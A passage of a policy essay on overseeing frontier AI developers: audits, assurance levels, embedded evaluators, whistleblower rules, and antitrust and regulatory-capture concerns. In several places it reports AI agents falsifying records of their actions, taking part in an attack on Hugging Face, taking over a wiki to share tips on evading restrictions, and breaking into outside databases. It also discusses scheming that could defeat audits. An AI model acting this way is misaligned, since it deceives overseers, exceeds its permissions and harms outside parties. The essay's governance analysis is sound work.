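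OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes fairly close to this design. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The advisory group has no veto, but the board committee can halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

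Internal audit, by contrast, checks whether everyone else followed the rules. A chief audit executive proposes a plan, the board approves it, and the auditors report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Listed companies and banks have long worked this way. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that checks at AI developers covered governance as a whole. Outside testers examined particular capabilities, and security certificates covered particular controls.

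Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a new way round the safeguards. An audit of governance is cheaper and stays valid for longer, but a company could pass one and still have a dangerous model. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment.

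Staff often know about a problem before any of these bodies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with its directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is slow for this industry. OpenAI released two flagship models 75 days apart, so a warning about one model could reach the directors after the next one is on sale.

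### One release decision

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on the 20th of the month. Its rules require the model to refuse at least 99 percent of a set of dangerous biology requests with the outer filters switched off. On the 8th, the risk team finds that it refuses 91 percent. The head of product replies that the filters catch what the model doesn't refuse, and that a rival is launching the same week.

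The head of risk refuses to approve the release, so the decision goes to the release committee, which makes an exception. The model will go out on time with its filters on, and engineers will fix the model's refusals within 14 days. The minutes record the reasons and the head of risk's objection.

Under the company's rules, every exception goes to the board committee before release. The directors read a reasonable argument (one of the two layers of protection works) and let the exception stand.

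On the 17th, an engineer notices that the filter results came from an older version than the one in the product. Her manager tells her the matter is closed. She uses a reporting channel that goes directly to the board committee, and the directors stop the release until the risk team repeats the tests. The new filter misses 6 percent of requests. If the two layers fail independently, about one request in 185 would get through (0.09 × 0.06), nine times as many as if the model had met the 99 percent rule.

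Without the engineer, the company would have released the model with everybody following the rules. Internal auditors later find a slower problem that she couldn't have seen either. Six of the past year's ten release decisions involved exceptions, and in four of those six the promised repair was late. Exceptions have become the normal procedure, which is hard to notice for people who deal with one release at a time.

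### What an outside audit could establish

All the bodies in this example work for the company or its shareholders and may share its hopes for a launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts with deep access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

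One proposal is for auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products last summer would have missed the internal research model that took part in the July attack. A company can also change a filter the day after the audit, or protect its public product well but leave the model weights exposed. Auditing components separately can also miss risks that arise only when they are used together.

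An auditor with more access can conclude more, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the upper two levels were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin in early 2026.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; selected documents | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system is a reliable help with new cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
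| AAL-2, moderate | Months; log samples, computing records, internal decisions, interviews across the company | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
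| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | The company kept to an agreed computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of evasion; a compromised chip supply | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares its written policies with what staff actually do, but still assumes that nobody is lying. The auditor drops that assumption only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for those nearest the lead.

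An audit that assumes managers are honest also has to assume that the models are. In January 2026 the proposal estimated that it would be "at least a few months" before AI systems could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. Six months later OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions, so an AAL-2 auditor working from samples of logs would now be wise to check whether an agent could have altered them.

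Two of the proposal's rules would make audits harder to misuse. An audit's conclusion would lapse if the model, its safeguards or its deployment changed materially. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

The larger difficulty is that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without saying how strict it must be, so an auditor may end up certifying that a company faithfully follows a weak one. The proposal's many contributors also include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the auditing. They know the subject better than almost anyone, but they would also benefit from demand for audits.

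### Evaluators who stay

An auditor usually checks a list of claims, reaches a conclusion and leaves. An embedded evaluator stays, so the company has less chance to prepare for scrutiny, and the evaluator can ask about a decision while people still remember why they made it. Brundage and colleagues see embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that the upper assurance levels need. They point out that US regulators of the largest banks and of nuclear power plants already use embedded auditors.

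Amodei also cited bank supervisors when he committed Anthropic to the idea in September. The comparison describes the evaluators' access well but not their authority. A bank can't remove its examiners, who work for a regulator that can demand records by law and order the bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them.

METR had tried a lighter version earlier in the year, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the pilot included access to the companies' most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, work with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and early talks with other organisations, including Hugging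 Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

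METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was growth in scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, which had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

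Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader is most useful for evidence of that kind.

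METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's own reporting. The public version, from August, described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from other numbers in that version. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

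METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for that disagreement without access to the private report.

### Who may publish

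Amodei said in September that the embedded evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported that the company would have no veto. Two earlier reviews help show how much this changed. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was conducted under terms that predated the October announcement.

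| Published in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit | METR signed off on the final wording |
| 20 October, on misalignment risk | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact | No redactions, and no change to the conclusions |
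| 5 November, on the speed of research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information | Heavy redactions, which METR was free to disclose |

Anthropic used its power over what reviewers could publish least in October, when that power was greatest. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had seen only a report, while the November team had seen the research itself and could have disclosed more. With deeper access, METR will probably keep reaching conclusions it can publish from evidence it can't. Its right to say what kind of evidence is missing therefore matters a great deal, because without it readers couldn't tell whether the evidence was weak or had been withheld.

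### Who pays and who can withdraw

Companies normally pay their auditors, and letting them choose who audits them has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company, require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer, and require contracts on standard, published terms. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying for audits, with progress towards a change by the end of 2026. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that limit because they have so few potential clients.

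METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. On a strict reading, METR meets only the financial criterion, since it couldn't do the work without Anthropic's credit, equipment and goodwill.

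Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it examines, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

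METR's published criticism is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to the developers it reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

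Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer. METR can tell the public that something is wrong at Anthropic, but it can't make the company fix it, and it has never claimed otherwise. An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said METR had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

The choice of scope has received too little attention. METR, for example, had agreed beforehand that its investigation of the July attack would not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The auditing proposal would let auditors widen an inquiry as they learned more.

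### Whether there are enough auditors

The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. All of them can probably sign a contract by then. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", and under that reading it already has several.

METR lists 27 technical staff outside its leadership. It would need 36 to send six people to each of the six companies, and more to build tests and investigate incidents. The FRONTIER Act would add to the demand for audits if Congress passes it. An AAL-2 audit that began on 31 December would take until spring at the earliest, while an AAL-1 audit could be finished by late January, just before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

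Large consulting and accounting firms have plenty of people and could work under or alongside the specialists, but they also have other business to protect. For example, Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors keep such work strictly separate from their audits.

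They also propose training academics as auditors and creating a body to inspect the auditors themselves. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board can examine audits and punish firms that do them badly. AI auditing has no equivalent, so a company can currently look for a lenient auditor with little risk.

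### How the rules have held up

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone leaves frontier development to less careful ones. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

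Anthropic paused some training in the summer and postponed a pretraining run in the autumn, even though it had already dropped its promise to pause, so the revision doesn't prove that safety frameworks are worthless. But it did remove outsiders' ability to hold the company to that promise. SB 53 restores a little of that ability by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

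Protection for staff came into question in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

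Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. But whoever was right, colleagues will talk less to outside evaluators if they can be fired for conversations that are part of their job. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator like METR. A company that admits embedded evaluators could close this gap itself by setting written rules on what staff may tell them and sending alleged breaches to someone who reports to the board.

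Anthropic has had public dissent too. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and published a post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reports that several current employees, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger, supported the post. That suggests people at Anthropic feel able to disagree in public, but it doesn't show that anyone with a concern can stop a release.

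The best-known comparison of AI companies' governance and auditing is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Independent experts grade each company using public documents and an optional questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. The grades depend on what companies disclose, so they would be too low for a secretive company with good practices and too high for one that documents good practices but follows them poorly. They also predate the incidents of 2026.

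### California's first year

SB 53 was meant to produce better evidence of how companies manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the law a year after it passed. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. The study defends this as a sensible first step when nobody knows enough to write detailed rules.

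During that year, hypothetical risks became documented ones as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. California has made more progress on the "trust" half of the bargain than on the "verify" half. According to the Carnegie study, the state still has to increase the supply of people able to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

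In one recent case, outsiders had to discover an incident themselves, which is a poor substitute for the developer reporting it. Nolan writes that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, researchers found that the company had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on evading restrictions.

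The study's own contributors illustrate the shortage of evaluators. By the time it was published, one of the writers had moved to Anthropic, one of the advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. The state, the companies and the auditors are all recruiting from the same small group. Waiting periods between such jobs would make auditors more independent, but would also reduce their number for the next few years.

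## The objection that safety requirements favour the largest companies

When the state, the companies and the auditors all recruit from the same few specialists, the richest employers usually get them. Smaller developers and their investors see this as part of a wider problem. They argue that safety capacity costs a small company about as much as a large one, that the largest companies help write the rules, and that a shared slowdown protects whoever is already ahead. A rule could make AI safer and still favour the largest companies in these ways, so showing that it works doesn't answer the objection.

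### The fixed-cost argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the argument about cost most fully. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that steep compliance costs would make startups divert money from their products and leave fewer companies in the market. The firm invests in startups, so it would profit from light rules for them. Appenzeller and Perault do not estimate compliance costs, but hypothetical figures can illustrate their argument.

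Suppose an adequate safety programme costs $50 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.5 percent of a $10 billion budget and 25 percent of a $200 million one. In practice, part of the cost grows with the company. If *F* is the fixed part, *B* is the annual budget, and *v* is the share of the budget that covers everything else, then:

safety cost as a share of budget = F/B + v

Both companies pay *v*, so the smaller one's disadvantage comes entirely from *F/B*. With these figures, that disadvantage is 24.5 percentage points.

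Some safety costs are fixed. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, whether the developer has fifty employees or five thousand. Keeping one person on duty at all times to answer alarms takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. A small company's weights are also as useful to a thief as a large company's if the models are equally capable.

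Other costs grow with use. At the error rate assumed earlier, 10 million agent sessions a day would produce enough false alarms to occupy nearly 150 reviewers, while 100,000 would occupy one or two. A model that does fewer tasks also has fewer chances to fail, so its developer can sometimes accept a higher failure rate per task.

The next table applies the $50 million cost to a large developer and to the leader, the startup and the adapter from the earlier example. The fourth column shows the case where shared tests and public testing reduce each company's own cost to $20 million, and the last column shows the case of a single $1 million audit.

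| Company | Annual budget | $50 million programme | $20 million after sharing | $1 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Large developer | $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Startup | $1.2 billion | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| Adapter | $200 million | 25% | 10% | 0.5% |

Supporters of safety requirements reply that a developer too small to test a dangerous model is probably too small to build one. This argument works well for the startup, which can spend $1.2 billion a year on AI research. A $50 million bill would certainly be a noticeable expense, but it is unlikely to make the company fail.

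The reply doesn't work for an adapter, a company that built a very capable product by improving someone else's open-weight model. Compute thresholds exempt the adapter, which spares the company that the cost would hurt most but leaves the public with a capable model that nobody may have tested properly. Whether the exemption is justified depends on how dangerous the model is, which is hard to know without the tests.

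### What the parts of a safety programme cost

Outside auditing is one of the cheaper safety requirements. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even the adapter could afford a moderate audit, and the most thorough audits would take perhaps 2 or 3 percent of its budget.

Staff cost much more. Anthropic is moving 100 or more people into safety work. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess and may be low for senior researchers, the total is at least $50 million a year. But Anthropic has many products and several large models, so its needs are a poor guide to a small developer's. METR assesses several companies' models with fewer than 30 technical staff outside its leadership. A small developer with one model might manage with 20 specialists, who would cost $10 million a year on the same guess.

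The computing power that safety research requires is harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. The 5 percent is an assumption. Gan also cites two much higher figures, though neither measures what any company has spent: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, over four years, of the computing power it had secured by then, and a call by Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

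Company accounts help only a little in measuring spending on safety. Gan reports that one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, but that total combines safety research with everything else the company does for itself. Even an inspector with full access would find it difficult to separate the two, because good safety research can also make a model more capable. A company that had to report the share it spent on safety could relabel some of its ordinary research as safety research.

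A legal minimum set as a percentage of computing power would avoid the fixed-cost problem, since every developer would give up the same proportion. But five percent of a small developer's computing power might not be enough to run the tests its model needs.

None of these prices measures the cost that a law adds. A company that would have hired a safety team anyway pays only for the extra reports and audits, so the total cost of its programme overstates the burden of regulation. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so the added cost for a developer that already tests its models is probably far below $50 million. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger against the federal proposals for compulsory testing and security, which would set standards that companies have to meet.

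### Sharing the work

Developers can share tests instead of each inventing their own. If ten of them share a $20 million set of tests, each pays $2 million, or a public institute can spread the cost over taxpayers. Sharing tests is the best practical answer to the fixed-cost argument, and it would also save a lot of duplicated work. However, somebody has to keep paying for new tests as the old ones become less useful, and no outside evaluator can take over a developer's monitoring, guard its weights or decide to stop its training run.

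Smaller developers may also have to wait for auditors, because the companies in the White House accord need them too and can outbid anyone else. Government testers are also short of capacity. According to the Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), people planning an industry standards body worry that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources to test increasingly complex frontier models. Public testing would help small developers most if the government reserved some of it for them.

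### Revenue thresholds as a remedy

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, which requires a definition of small. Appenzeller and Perault reject definitions based on the cost of training. They give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by retraining one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on about a million examples of reasoning. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but producing the examples probably cost millions. Including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research might bring the total nearer to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would therefore cover or exempt the same model depending on which costs were counted.

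Appenzeller and Perault also think compute thresholds go out of date too quickly. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters, and two years later that would have covered almost every commercial model. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that regulators can raise thresholds fast enough.

They prefer a revenue test because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is a fair measure of what most businesses can afford, but not of what an AI developer funded by investors can. A $500 million revenue threshold on its own would exempt the startup and cover the adapter, although the startup spends six times as much on research.

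Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would exempt even the imaginary leader, with its $40 billion in sales. They object to a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, which would cover all three companies.

The DeepSeek example also counts against this objection, because if a company can finish a strong model for less than $1,000, a company with no sales might have a dangerous one. Critics of safety requirements would answer that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. But July's attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before there were any users to regulate.

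SB 53 uses both compute and revenue tests, which exempts smaller frontier developers from its heavier duties. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei cites this exemption as evidence that Anthropic tries to spare smaller companies. Frazier also warns that Amodei has a large financial stake in the subject, and that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. One plausible reason is that a bank buying from a small AI company will ask for the same safety documents that the law requires from large AI companies.

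The threshold also creates a sudden jump in duties. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on all the heavier duties the next year, and if these did require a $50 million programme, it would cost 10 percent of that revenue. Lawmakers could phase in the duties as revenue rises from, say, $250 million to $1 billion.

### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the most forceful recent accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay. He called the leading laboratories' plans "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant companies both defining the standards and deciding how fast the technology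 advances.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. The firms earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Gomez says there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won a broad exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

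The credit-rating case is a good warning mostly about evaluators, because rating firms are the equivalent of METR or an AI auditor, not of OpenAI. The regulator could have let in more competitors by publishing its approval criteria, and whoever approves AI auditors can do that from the start. Auditors would still depend on the companies that pay them.

Cohere has a commercial interest in objecting, because it gains customers if governments come to distrust the leading American companies. It sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, often in countries that would like an alternative to American suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed in April to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion. The same article includes a plea for concentrating resources on a few champions, which is hard to reconcile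 with a general objection to favouring particular companies.

The leading companies have at least as much at stake. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. Since nearly everyone in this argument stands to gain or lose money, it is more useful to examine what they ask for than their motives.

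On that test, the evidence for capture is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have supported state laws whose heaviest duties fall on themselves, and Lehane wants federal rules to exempt startups and most open-weight models. Companies trying to hold back their rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. Large companies also disagree with one another. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against such a body.

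More companies pass a fixed compute threshold every year, so an exemption for those below it can become less generous without a change in the law. The companies that help write a standard will also tend to recommend the tests and controls they already use. This needn't be dishonest, since most engineers believe their own methods are the sensible ones. Complying with such a standard costs these companies almost nothing, while everyone else has to build what it requires.

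Free-market critics differ on how much of this is a problem. In testimony to Congress, Chilson (2025) argued that policymakers can best increase competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made with the White House a positive step in many ways, though he says they leave questions unanswered. Voluntary commitments create no legal barrier to entry, which probably explains why a libertarian can welcome them.

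### A shared slowdown

The third complaint is that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Allyn (2026) reports this view from critics in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

The objection that a slowdown favours the largest companies is stronger against one that applies to every developer than against one that applies only to the leaders. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leaders agree to lose three months of progress over the next year. If the follower continues at its old speed, it ends the year three months behind. If the agreement binds the follower too, the gap stays at six months.

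The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to classify, because they would make companies show adequate safeguards before passing set levels of capability. The leaders would reach each level first and already have large safety teams. A follower that caught up technically might have to stop while it built its own. In the meantime, the leaders could sign up customers and spend less on staying ahead. But if a limit held the leaders back long enough, several companies would end up selling equally capable models, and prices would fall.

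### The planned standards authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

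Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

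Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices American stockbrokers. The comparison leaves out the government's role, which matters most here. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. No one would have those powers over the planned AI authority.

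The companies initially wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three laboratories to agree on standards among themselves first. So opponents of regulation helped produce the arrangement that most worries critics of regulatory capture, in which the leading companies write the standards and no public body can overrule them.

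The authority would decide which models need evaluation. According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers, who might have little say in setting them.

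It is reasonable to fear that safety requirements will favour the largest companies. No open-weight model could meet a standard that required developers to monitor all use, because anyone can run a downloaded copy in private. There is a safety argument for such a standard, but it would also remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell which reason had persuaded the people who wrote it.

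Other critics want more people involved in decisions about safety. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) quotes Gomez's complaint about leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". When AI executives offered G7 leaders a similar partnership in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. That seems better than rejecting common standards altogether, because smaller companies need them too. Without a standard, each large customer can demand something different.

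### Whether the companies need an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do together. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge others by their actual effect on competition under the "rule of reason."

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, thinks a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, and he doesn't trust profit-maximising companies to choose the best pace for society. They would choose the most profitable one, which he expects to be much slower. Courts treat an honest standard-setting organisation far more favourably under the rule of reason. He says about 600 private ones operate in the United States, and that their members may even agree not to deploy a product the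 organisation has identified as unsafe.

He describes three cases that show where the limits are:

- In *Eliason*, a court upheld an organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators. A company that failed them would have had to show discrimination in favour of its competitors, or conduct that was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.
- In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes in a fire-safety body to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. Plastic conduit spread quickly after the body reversed its decision.
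- In *Hydrolevel*, competitors gave an engineering society false information that led it to disapprove a rival's valve, and the Supreme Court found grounds for antitrust liability.

On this reasoning, the planned authority could probably set common tests and qualifications for auditors without special permission, as long as it treated outsiders fairly. A promise not to release a model that fails an agreed test also looks defensible. An agreement not to train larger models before a certain date looks much riskier. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed fall between these two, because a company could go beyond them by improving its safeguards.

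A voluntary standard can still exclude companies from a market. Hovenkamp notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet approved standards. If insurers or large customers insisted on the authority's certificate, a small developer would need one to do business, even if the law didn't require it.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower bill, introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July, that would exempt laboratories from antitrust law when they share information about threats. As described, it wouldn't cover an agreement on the pace of development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and want to set terms for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

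Most specialists seem to think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most commonly, they rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert recalled the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.

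The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument about a waiver suggests. Pacing remains the difficult part, and a public rule would solve it more cleanly than an exemption, because companies that each obey a legal limit on their pace have not made an agreement with one another, and the official who sets the limit holds no shares in them.

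### Data that would settle the dispute

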